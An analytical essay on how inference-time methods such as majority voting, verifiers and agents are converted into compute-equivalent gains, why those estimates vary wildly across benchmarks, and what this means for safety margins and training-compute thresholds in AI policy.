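Turning on thinking raised Qwen3-8B's AIME score by 46 points and its writing scores by less than one point, but points on the two kinds of test measure different things. The compute-equivalent gain avoids this problem by expressing every improvement as a multiple of training compute. Yet by one calculation, majority voting was worth about 700 times the training compute on one set of math problems and 1.2 times on another.

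### From points to training compute

A compute-equivalent gain depends on how many points a method adds to a score and on how many points extra training compute would add to the same score. Suppose accuracy on a benchmark rises by b points each time training compute grows tenfold, and a method adds d points. Matching the method by training alone would take d/b tenfold increases, so

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(d/b)

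| Points the method adds (d) | Points from ten times the training compute (b) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 32 |

A three-point gain is equivalent to doubling training compute on one benchmark and multiplying it by 32 on another. The second figure is so large only because extra training compute barely raises scores on that benchmark. It is even larger than the figure for a method that adds 15 points.

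Davidson and colleagues used this kind of calculation for a verifier that learned from human judgments of each step in a math solution. It scored about 8 points higher than a verifier that learned only from final answers. A model with roughly 200 times the training compute had scored 20 points higher, so they estimated that the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 200^(8/20), or about 8. Because the ratio is an exponent, modest errors in it can change the estimate substantially. The factor would have been 17 if the larger model's advantage had been 15 points, and 5 if it had been 25 points.

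### Estimates from other people's results

Davidson and colleagues made 13 estimates in all. Some are lower bounds, like the figure of 26 for the GPT-3 verifier. Where a paper didn't show a smaller model with the method beating a larger one, they had two other ways to calculate the gain:

- If the smaller model came close to the larger one, the ratio of their training compute served as a rough estimate.
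- Otherwise, if the paper gave scores for at least three sizes of ordinary model, they fitted a curve to those scores and calculated how much compute would match the method.

When a benchmark had several suitable pairs of models, the estimates generally used the pair with the highest gain, which favors the model sizes at which a method looks best. But the estimates compared each method with the strongest ordinary baseline available, which lowers the estimated gains.

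They also left out results that a language model had graded. This excluded most of the evidence on open-ended writing, where such models produce many of the scores. The published estimates therefore come mainly from tasks whose answers are easy to grade.

### Majority voting on four tests

The widest range of compute equivalents comes from Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM with further training on scientific papers. Minerva's developers kept the mathematical symbols that ordinary data cleaning often strips out. They tested the model with a single answer and with majority voting. Davidson and colleagues estimated how much training compute PaLM would need to match Minerva, assuming that PaLM's score rises linearly with the logarithm of that compute.

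The last column below shows the combined gain divided by the gain from fine-tuning alone, which is the factor that voting added. OCWCourses contains problems from university courses, and MMLU-STEM contains the science and mathematics questions from MMLU.

| Test | Size of the baseline model | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and voting | Factor added by voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8 billion | 1,700 | 1,200,000 | 706 |
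| OCWCourses | 8 billion | 67 | 2,400 | 36 |
| MMLU-STEM | 62 billion | 5 | 12 | 2.4 |
| GSM8K | 62 billion | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |

Voting has the smallest compute equivalent on grade-school word problems and the largest on competition problems, although it works the same way on both. Taken at face value, the table contradicts the idea that word problems inflate estimates, because voting appears to be worth less compute on GSM8K than on a multiple-choice science test.

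The estimates for the two harder tests use a baseline model with 8 billion parameters, while those for the two easier tests use one with 62 billion. Some of the difference in compute equivalents may come from model size.

The largest estimates also rely on extrapolating far beyond the data. PaLM's biggest version took about 67 times as much training compute as its smallest, so the estimate of 1,200,000 requires the straight line to continue for another factor of 18,000 in compute. Davidson and colleagues call some of these values implausibly high and suspect that a straight line is the wrong shape. Accuracy often rises slowly while a model gets almost everything wrong, then faster once it begins to succeed. A line fitted to the slow part underestimates b and therefore overestimates the gain.

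The smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM on MATH and OCWCourses. Without any extrapolation, that puts the gain from fine-tuning alone above 67, but it does not give a figure for voting.

The low figure for GSM8K is also doubtful. Forty votes added 17.9 points to PaLM's own score on this test. If voting added about as much to Minerva, a factor of only 1.2 would mean that ten times the training compute would add more than 100 points, even allowing for rounding, which is impossible on a test scored from 0 to 100. Davidson and colleagues also state elsewhere that the combined gain on the easier tests was 30, but their table gives 6 and 12. The table is therefore better evidence that the conversion is unstable than that voting is worth little on word problems.

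### Thousands of programs and a few example tests

AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, provides two estimates outside math. For each problem, it writes thousands of programs and discards those that fail the example tests in the problem statement. It then submits ten of the rest and gets credit if any is correct. A simple version picks the ten at random. The full version groups the programs by their behavior on further test inputs, which another model writes, and submits one from each of the ten largest groups.

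With 1,000 programs per problem, a 300-million-parameter model with all of AlphaCode's improvements solved 7.5% of the problems, while a 1-billion-parameter model with none of them solved 6.7%. The larger model had taken about six times as much training compute, so Davidson and colleagues put the combined compute-equivalent gain above 6.

They list this as a gain from choosing among solutions, but very little of it seems to come from selection. Most of the improvements changed how the model learned from its training examples. When AlphaCode's developers added the improvements one at a time to the billion-parameter model, it solved 12.4% of problems before they added the grouping step and 12.2% after.

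Taking more samples made a much larger difference. With a million programs per problem, the 300-million-parameter model beat a 9-billion-parameter model with 1,000. The larger model took about 100 times as much compute to train, so the compute-equivalent gain from taking 1,000 times as many samples is above 100. The small model uses less compute per program, so generating its million programs takes only about 33 times as much compute as generating the large model's thousand.

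AlphaCode's gain of more than 100 exceeds the 26 for the GPT-3 verifier on GSM8K, so the conversion does not always favor math. But AlphaCode's gain depends on the example tests, which reject nearly all the wrong programs before the system has to choose. Checking programs against three examples also recovered most of the possible gain for Codex. On a programming task without examples, a million attempts would help far less, because the system would have to find ten good programs among them some other way.

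The two estimates also use different baselines. The verifier's gain compares 100 samples with a single answer, while AlphaCode's gain of 100 compares a million samples with a thousand and so excludes the benefit of the first thousand.

### Weak baselines

One of the highest lower bounds comes from a task with free-text answers. WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 that can use a web browser, and its developers combined it with best-of-n. On TruthfulQA, adding the browser and best-of-n to a model with 760 million parameters helped more than increasing its size to 175 billion. Davidson and colleagues therefore put the compute-equivalent gain above 220, more than eight times the figure for the verifier on GSM8K.

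The result measures the browser and best-of-n together, with no separate figure for selection, so it doesn't show that math understates what selection can do elsewhere. Size also seems to have helped little on this test. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 there too. When a larger model is hardly better than a smaller one, almost any useful method gets a high compute-equivalent gain.

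The highest estimates may reflect benchmarks on which scaling works poorly, and Davidson and colleagues warn that the choice of published comparisons makes this more likely. Researchers are more inclined to compare their method with a larger model when the comparison makes the method look good. When the method does badly, they may leave the larger model out of the paper, and then no one can calculate a gain.

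A baseline can also look weak because its developers trained it badly. PaLM's largest version was trained on too little text for its size, so it improved on the smaller versions less than it should have. Davidson and colleagues estimated from PaLM's results that chain-of-thought prompting was equivalent to about 9 times the training compute on GSM8K and more than 67 times on a task that involves joining letters. They then repeated the calculation with Anthropic models that had probably been trained on a more suitable amount of text. On seven of eight datasets, the gain was equivalent to only 1.2 to 2 times the training compute. Most of these datasets were also less mathematical, so better training explains only part of the drop. The Minerva estimates use the same PaLM models as their baseline, so they are probably too high as well.

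Chain-of-thought prompting helped more on the eighth dataset, the algebra problems of AQuA, than on any of the other seven. Yet the estimate for AQuA was 0.05, which would mean that writing out the steps was as harmful as losing 95% of the training compute. The larger of the two Anthropic models had scored lower than the smaller one, so b was negative and the formula turned an improvement into a loss. Davidson and colleagues call this estimate meaningless.

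### Why agents mostly have no figure

The formula also fails when training compute makes no difference. A language model that can only write text cannot change a customer's order, however much training it has had. A program that lets the model use the shop's database might raise its success rate from zero to 60%, but b is zero, so d/b is undefined. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues say the measure is not meaningful for many agent systems.

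LATS is an agent system that explores several courses of action and learns from the ones that fail. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, but a common estimate is that GPT-4 took ten times as much as GPT-3.5, so the compute-equivalent gain would be above 10. LATS uses about 80 times as much inference compute per problem.

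On HotpotQA, LATS scored 39 points more than an earlier agent. GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 with simple prompts, so the estimated compute-equivalent gain is 10^(39/15), or about 400. This estimate rests on two models and an uncertain figure for their compute. It also assumes that training helps an agent as much as it helps a model with a simple prompt, which may not be true. Davidson and colleagues call the estimate very uncertain and suggest comparing agents with other agents on the same tasks.

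### How the gain changes with model size

A method may help large models more than small ones, or the reverse. Suppose an ordinary model gains 10 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, and the same model with some method gains 12. If the method adds 5 points at one size, its compute-equivalent gain there is 10^(5/10), or 3.2. With 100 times the training compute, the method adds 9 points, and its compute-equivalent gain rises to 10^(9/10), or 7.9.

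Davidson and colleagues note that the gain could equally be defined as the compute a developer could save by using the method while keeping the same score. In this example, the saving at the smaller size is a factor of 10^(5/12), or 2.6, compared with 3.2 under the first definition. The two definitions give the same result only if the method is equivalent to the same multiple of compute at every size.

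*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) shows how large this effect can be for training methods. It compares transformers, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM, by training both at several sizes and measuring how well they predict text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2017 gives a ratio of about 77. The paper therefore treats the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute instead of a single number.

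The choice of baseline can even determine whether there appears to be any progress. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large models that use only part of their parameters for each token. The gain over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of about 2, while the gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year because LSTMs fall further behind as compute increases.

They also found that gains from different methods do not simply multiply. The separate gains from several improvements would multiply to 21.7, but using them together gave 7.9. Davidson and colleagues had suspected something similar for methods that developers add after training. The factors for voting on Minerva's tests therefore apply to a model that already has the fine-tuning, and voting with ordinary PaLM could be worth more or less.

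For *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues also ran their own experiments instead of relying on published scores. In small models, improvements that help at every scale had a combined gain of up to 3.5. Both studies concern training methods, so they don't directly measure the gains from voting or best-of-n. The gain from selection may shrink as models grow. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that larger language models benefited less from selection than smaller ones, whereas chain-of-thought prompting has often helped larger models more.

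Epoch AI's newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticizes the LSTM comparison for extrapolating results from small training runs across about five orders of magnitude. It also collects estimates of how quickly the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls, which range from a factor of 1.1 a year to a factor of 300. Developers often don't publish their training compute, and few benchmarks stay useful long enough to reveal a trend. An estimate for an inference-time method on one benchmark faces the same problems with even less data.

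The gain also depends on whether the baseline model was trained to give single answers or to be sampled repeatedly. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that the best way to train a model depends on how many samples it will later draw. A developer who plans to draw many samples should train a smaller model on more text, since each sample then takes less compute. A model that is ideal for single answers may therefore be a poor choice for repeated sampling.

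### How much inference compute replaces training compute

The compute-equivalent gain doesn't count the compute needed to use a method. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimates how much inference compute makes up for less training. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reprints the main figures. For repeated sampling, the figures depend heavily on how easily a system can check an answer.

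| Cost of checking | Most training compute saved | Extra inference compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| Expensive | 10 times | 28 times |

When answers are easy to check, extra inference can replace a hundred times more training compute than when they are not, because additional samples keep helping for much longer. Each tenfold saving in training compute still requires, on average, a hundredfold increase in inference compute. Villalobos and Atkinson were thinking of tasks such as writing a formal proof or a program that must pass automatic tests, and they expected few economically important tasks to be this easy to check.

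Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, published by Forethought, draws on the same research for a rule of thumb that ten times as much inference compute often improves performance as much as three to ten times as much training compute. The figures for answers that are easy to check are at the bottom of that range, and those for answers that are hard to check are a little higher, at about five times.

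Math word problems come with an answer key in a test but not in use, so which row applies depends on the setting. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* that much of Villalobos and Atkinson's analysis of language models assumed that the correct answer was known, in which case accuracy equals coverage. Their own study covers selecting an answer without the key.

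The experiment tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on the MATH benchmark. The model either revised its answers several times or searched for a solution with the help of a verifier that scored each step. The experiment compared it with a model about 14 times as large that answered once, giving both the same total compute for training and use.

How many extra samples this allows depends on how much people will use the model. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, and R is the number of tokens written in use divided by the number read in training, the smaller model can spend

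M + 3(M − 1)/R

times as much inference compute as it would on single answers. The factor of 3 is there because processing a token in training takes about three times as much computation as writing one. With M = 14, the smaller model can spend about 258 times as much at R = 0.16, 63 times at R = 0.79, and only 16 times at R = 22. The more people use a model, the less the saving on training can pay for.

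Snell and colleagues divided the questions into five groups by how often the smaller model answered them correctly. Extra inference generally did better than the larger model on easy and medium questions or when usage was light, but the larger model generally did better on hard questions or when usage was heavy. On the hardest fifth, extra inference helped very little. The same method can therefore be worth more than a 14-fold increase in model size on some MATH problems and much less on others, so the average for the whole test depends on its mix of easy and hard questions.

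*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a simplified mathematical model of selection. Drawing more samples helps more than adding training data if the reward model is good and the task is easy enough, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

Several choices in the MATH experiment favor extra inference. Snell and colleagues sorted the questions with the answer key and did not count the 2,048 samples per question that this took. They trained the smaller model to revise or check answers to MATH problems. They also chose MATH partly because they expected extra inference to help most when a model already has the necessary knowledge and mainly needs to reason from it. On questions that depend on facts the model lacks, the larger model would probably have a greater advantage.

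*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a more recent estimate, comparing groups of reasoning models with different amounts of training compute on GPQA Diamond, a science test. To score 70%, the group with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens, while the other group needed 111,300. The article describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times as many, in line with Villalobos and Atkinson. But 1.6 million is only 14 times 111,300, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude more. Models with less training compute also tend to be smaller and use less computation per token, so the difference in total computation is probably smaller still.

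These figures come from different models by different developers, so training methods may explain part of the gap. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b allow a closer comparison, because they were released on the same day and the larger model used about nine times as much training compute. Ruiloba Portilla measured how quickly each model's score rose as it reasoned for longer. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, a successor to the customer-service test tau-bench, the smaller model gained more.

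## How should an estimate from math be carried over to another task?

When an AI system reviews insurance claims, the gain from inference-time compute depends on how often the model is right about claims, how well its answers can be checked, and how fast extra training compute would raise its score. A company that wants such a system therefore can't apply the GSM8K figure of 26 times the training compute, even with a fixed reduction, but it can measure all three factors on a sample of claims.

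### Measuring the new task

1. Collect a sample of the new tasks and a reliable way to grade them, such as past claims with known outcomes. Have the model attempt each task several times. This gives its single-attempt accuracy and coverage.
2. Run the verifier that the system will have in use on every answer. Record the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers it accepts.
3. Use the success formula for imperfect verifiers to predict accuracy with the number of samples the system will draw.
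4. Give the same tasks, once each, to several ordinary models trained with different amounts of compute. The rise in score per tenfold increase in compute is b.
5. Convert the predicted gain d into 10^(d/b). Repeat the calculation with higher and lower values for the uncertain inputs, and report the range beside the gain in points.

The verifier in step 2 needs to be separate from the answer key in step 1, or the predicted accuracy will equal coverage. If the system votes or compares answers in pairs, it has no acceptance rates to measure, so an evaluator can instead run the selection method on the sampled answers and grade its choices.

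Suppose the model is right 30% of the time, the verifier accepts 90% of right answers, and tenfold training compute adds 15 points. In the first row of the table, all tasks are equally hard and samples are unlimited. In the lower two rows, the average is still 30%, but the model is right 55% of the time on half the tasks and 5% of the time on the other half.

| Tasks | Samples | Gain if the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers | Compute equivalent | Gain if it accepts 40% | Compute equivalent |
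|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally hard | unlimited | 49 points | 2,000 | 19 points | 19 |
| Equally hard | 4 | 34 points | 190 | 17 points | 14 |
| Half easy, half hard | unlimited | 32 points | 130 | 12 points | 6 |
| Half easy, half hard | 4 | 21 points | 25 | 11 points | 5 |

In the first row, the better verifier is worth about 100 times as much training compute as the worse one, but with four samples and uneven tasks it is worth about five times as much. Real tasks are usually uneven, so the bottom rows are more realistic.

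The figure of 2,000 also assumes that accuracy rises in a straight line over more than three orders of magnitude of training compute. If the baseline is already one of the largest models, nobody has trained a model with enough compute to confirm this. An S-shaped curve with the same slope at 30% lowers the 2,000 to about 1,200 and the 19 to 14. If scores on the test level off below 79%, perhaps because some questions are defective, no amount of training compute would match the method, and the equivalent is undefined.

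An error in the slope matters more when the gain is large. If the slope is 12 points per tenfold increase instead of 15, the 2,000 becomes 13,000 and the 25 in the bottom row becomes 57. If it is 18, they become 550 and 15.

### What a small labeled sample can predict

Iyengar tested a planning method, SPLIT, that resembles the first three steps. It uses a small labeled pilot sample, typically 32 answers per task, to choose, within a budget, which models to sample, how many answers to draw and how much checking to do. Iyengar gave it half the tasks in each test and scored its plans on the other half, using stored answers from earlier studies.

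The best version of SPLIT for each setting fell 0.02 to 0.65 percentage points short of the best plan in hindsight. Every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting. Always using the strongest model fell about 12 points short on MATH with a simulated verifier, because the lowest budgets were too small for even one sample from a 70-billion-parameter Llama. SPLIT spent the same money on three samples from the 8-billion-parameter version and solved 36% of the problems.

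Rules that work on math can also fail elsewhere. Calling a judge model only once per answer scored 0.1 points below the best plan on MATH-500 but 2.6 points below it on GPQA.

These results are better evidence for planning than for compute equivalents. A planner only has to rank the options, and an error that affects them all equally doesn't change the ranking. In the MATH test, the largest error in SPLIT's predicted accuracy averaged 11 points, yet its plans fell only about half a point short of the best. A gain is the difference between two scores on the same tasks, so part of that error would cancel. But SPLIT's error varied by about 7 points from one plan to another. At 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, an error of 7 points changes a compute equivalent by a factor of about three.

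Iyengar also used SPLIT to predict accuracy with far more samples than the pilot contained, and compared its predictions with those made by fitting a power law, a simple curve, to the pilot's results and extending the curve.

| Prediction | Average error of SPLIT | Average error of the power law |
|---|---|---|
| MATH and CodeContests, simulated verifier | 1.9 points | 7.6 points |
| CodeContests, public tests as verifier | 2.1 points | 2.8 points |
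| Software patches that score above a threshold | 2.7 points | 6.7 points |
| MATH and CodeContests, coverage only | 3.3 points | 2.6 points |
| Software patches, highest score submitted | 3.3 points | 1.6 points |

SPLIT helps most when false acceptances make accuracy level off, because the power law keeps rising. It did worse than the power law on coverage, where there is no verifier to model, and on best-of-n, where the result depends on a few answers with extreme scores.

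Averaging error rates over all questions caused the twofold overestimate of the gain from extra judge calls on GPQA. When SPLIT kept each pilot question's rates separate, it predicted a gain of 4.6 points with 64 samples, close to the actual 4.8.

A pilot also goes out of date. In one test, Iyengar treated 175 software agents as repeated attempts at the same issues and predicted their combined coverage. When a small pilot contained only the oldest agents, every forecasting method badly underestimated how much coverage the later agents would add. The verifier also has to be measured again whenever the model that writes the answers changes.

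### Forecasting with an average task

Some forecasters need an estimate for tasks nobody has sampled. Lifland, Becker and Campos (2024) faced this problem in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, their work for SaferAI, an organization that assesses risks from advanced models. They wanted to know how much more capable a model becomes after it is released openly or stolen. The model itself stays the same, but users keep finding better ways to prompt it, give it tools and choose among its answers.

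They started from the estimates by Davidson and colleagues, added some of their own, and adjusted each to an imagined average task. Their rough rule was to consider five kinds of task, including math and coding, and to count only a fifth of the measured gain if a method helps with just one of them. They did not apply this rule consistently. It would cut the GSM8K verifier's gain from 26 to about 5, but they put it at 20 because the verifier seemed only somewhat specific to that dataset. The experiments on other subjects support a larger discount for a verifier trained only on math.

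Voting needed less adjustment. Lifland and colleagues compared PaLM with LaMDA, an older Google model trained with about a seventh of the compute. By their calculation, voting with LaMDA was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 1.7 on GSM8K, by 2 on two other arithmetic tests, and by 1.4 to 1.5 on two school-science tests. They used 1.5 for the average task. All of these tests have short answers, so the close agreement isn't evidence of how much voting would help with essays or long agent runs.

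They then had to combine methods that partly do the same job. They grouped the methods into categories, ranked the categories by gain, and gave each one less weight than the one before:

total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × …

Here C₀ is the largest gain, C₁ the next largest, and M a number between 0 and 1 that they set at 0.6 by judgment. Gains of 100, 30 and 10 would combine to about 1,800, instead of the 30,000 that comes from multiplying them. They estimated that new methods add about one order of magnitude of compute-equivalent gain a year. With M between 0.3 and 0.8, the estimate ranges from 0.6 to 1.6 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 4 to 40.

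Lifland and colleagues warn readers not to take the estimate too seriously, and they came to see major flaws in the measure. It is inflated on tasks where training compute helps little, and there may be a limit to how much any method can improve a weak model. For example, they doubt that anyone could find enhancements that make GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. They recommend testing methods on benchmarks from the domain of interest and tracking scores directly, especially over long periods.

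### Margins for later improvement

Developers face the same problem when they test a model for dangerous abilities. A model that falls just short of a danger level today may reach it in a few months, when someone finds a better way to use it, so developers leave a safety margin.

Anthropic formerly asked whether a model was unlikely to reach a danger level "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". The Future of Life Institute's (2025) comparison of company policies lists two triggers for full testing under Anthropic's approach: a fourfold rise in effective compute, which also counts improvements in training methods, or six months of further fine-tuning. Lifland and colleagues' rough estimate implies that six months of new methods would multiply effective compute by about 3, with a range of 2 to 6, so the two triggers are of similar size. But a single good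 verifier can add more than either. In the worked example, four times the training compute adds 9 points, while the better verifier adds 21 points with only four samples on uneven tasks.

The main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has no numerical margin for later enhancements. Anthropic instead commits to publishing a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, with its reasoning about whether the benefits justify those risks. It also publishes an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. Frequent reports shorten the time in which new methods can accumulate unnoticed, but each report still depends on judgment about what users might achieve before the next one.

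Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds" that should flag when a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment. Google tries to test with the inference compute and software that users are likely to add. It may test more often or move the thresholds if progress makes its "safety buffer" too small, but it gives no general size for that buffer. Google also notes that other people may work much harder than its own testers to draw out a model's abilities, which is a reason for caution in the tests. The exception is AI research, where Google expects no outside group to try much harder than it does.

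Developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code agree to a safety margin that allows for "capability improvements after the time of assessment" and for tests that failed to draw out a model's full abilities. Their tests must at least match the methods that relevant misusers could use, such as adjusting inference compute. They must update their report on a model if more inference compute materially changes what it can do and undermines the case that its risks are acceptable.

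This wording allows a separate estimate for each danger, which fits the evidence better than a fixed multiple. However, two companies can choose very different margins for the same risk, and an outsider may have no simple way to compare them.

A benchmark that stands in for a dangerous ability can mislead if inference-time methods help more on one than on the other. A template safety policy from METR, an organization that tests AI models, sets benchmark scores that a model must stay below, allows the tests to include majority voting, and uses trends to forecast how much training compute would take a model over the limit. Such a test will overstate the danger if voting helps much more on the benchmark than on the dangerous task. It can also miss most of the gain on the dangerous task if only that task has a clear signal of success.

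### Thresholds set in training compute

Laws often use training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Inference-time methods don't change that number, however much they improve results.

A model trained with 10²⁴ operations is at a tenth of the threshold. In the first row of the worked example, the weaker verifier is worth a factor of 19, so the system would perform on that task like a model well above the threshold. With uneven tasks, the factor is only 5 or 6, and the system would perform like a model below it. The same model and verifier can therefore fall on either side of the threshold, depending on how difficulty varies between tasks.

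Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind argue that training compute has become a less reliable guide to a model's ability. The inference budget and the tools around a model affect what it can do but don't count toward a training-compute threshold. Some training computation also has much more effect than the rest. Their example is o1, which scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. They think the reasoning training behind this gain probably took less than 10% of the compute used in GPT-4o's initial training, though OpenAI has not published the figures. Other relevant computation, such as training a reward model, often goes uncounted.

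They still see a use for thresholds. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, auditors can check the figure afterward, and it is comparable across companies. The most capable models will probably continue to come from the largest runs, so a threshold can pick out models for closer testing even if it can't measure what they can do. Inference-time methods weaken this argument less than they might seem to, because the developers of the largest models can use them too. These methods matter more for judging what a smaller, unregulated model can do when someone pays for many attempts.

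A threshold can also cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the European code expected its safety chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 companies, and they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. Lowering the threshold to account for inference-time gains would add many more models, most of them far from the frontier.

### One multiplier or several

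There is a reasonable case for applying one large multiplier to every task as a cautious upper bound. For many dangerous tasks, nobody has a labeled sample, and collecting one could be dangerous. Developers also can't know which verifiers other people will build. A common multiplier is quick to apply and easy to compare across companies, and if it is too high, the immediate result is some unnecessary testing.

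But gains on other tasks can exceed the math figure of 26. AlphaCode gained more than a factor of 100 by drawing more programs, and WebGPT gained more than 220 from a browser and best-of-n together. A multiplier of 2,000 would cover both, as well as the better verifier in the worked example. Applying it to the European threshold would bring in models trained with only 5 × 10²¹ operations. By the figures in Lifland and colleagues, that is slightly less than the training compute of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an early open model that solved 6.4% of the HumanEval programming problems. A rule that treats such a weak model as a possible danger would not help anyone decide which models to examine.

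Overstated gains can also mislead forecasters and companies. A forecaster who applies the GSM8K gain to legal advice or research reports would predict rapid progress from sampling alone, although best-of-n selection by the agents' own confidence added less than half a point on reports. A company might choose a small model with many samples for such work, expecting it to match a larger one, and get worse results for more money.

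Applying the same discount to every task can be more dangerous. Someone who has seen how little voting improves essays might allow only a small margin for gains on every task, including finding flaws in computer systems. But an attacker can often run an attack and see at once whether it works, so extra attempts can keep helping, much as larger token budgets did in AISI's security exercises. The small margin would underestimate gains on the tasks where they do the most harm.

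A task-specific estimate avoids both mistakes if the evaluator has a representative sample and measures the verifier people will actually use. For a dangerous task, it is safer to assume that someone will find an exact check and to use coverage as the upper bound. In the example with uneven tasks, coverage is 70% with ten attempts, a gain of 40 points over a single attempt. With 100 attempts it is nearly 100%, so the evaluator also has to estimate how many attempts an attacker could make. This bound applies only to gains from selecting among attempts. A new tool, longer reasoning or a way to merge partial answers could raise performance above it.
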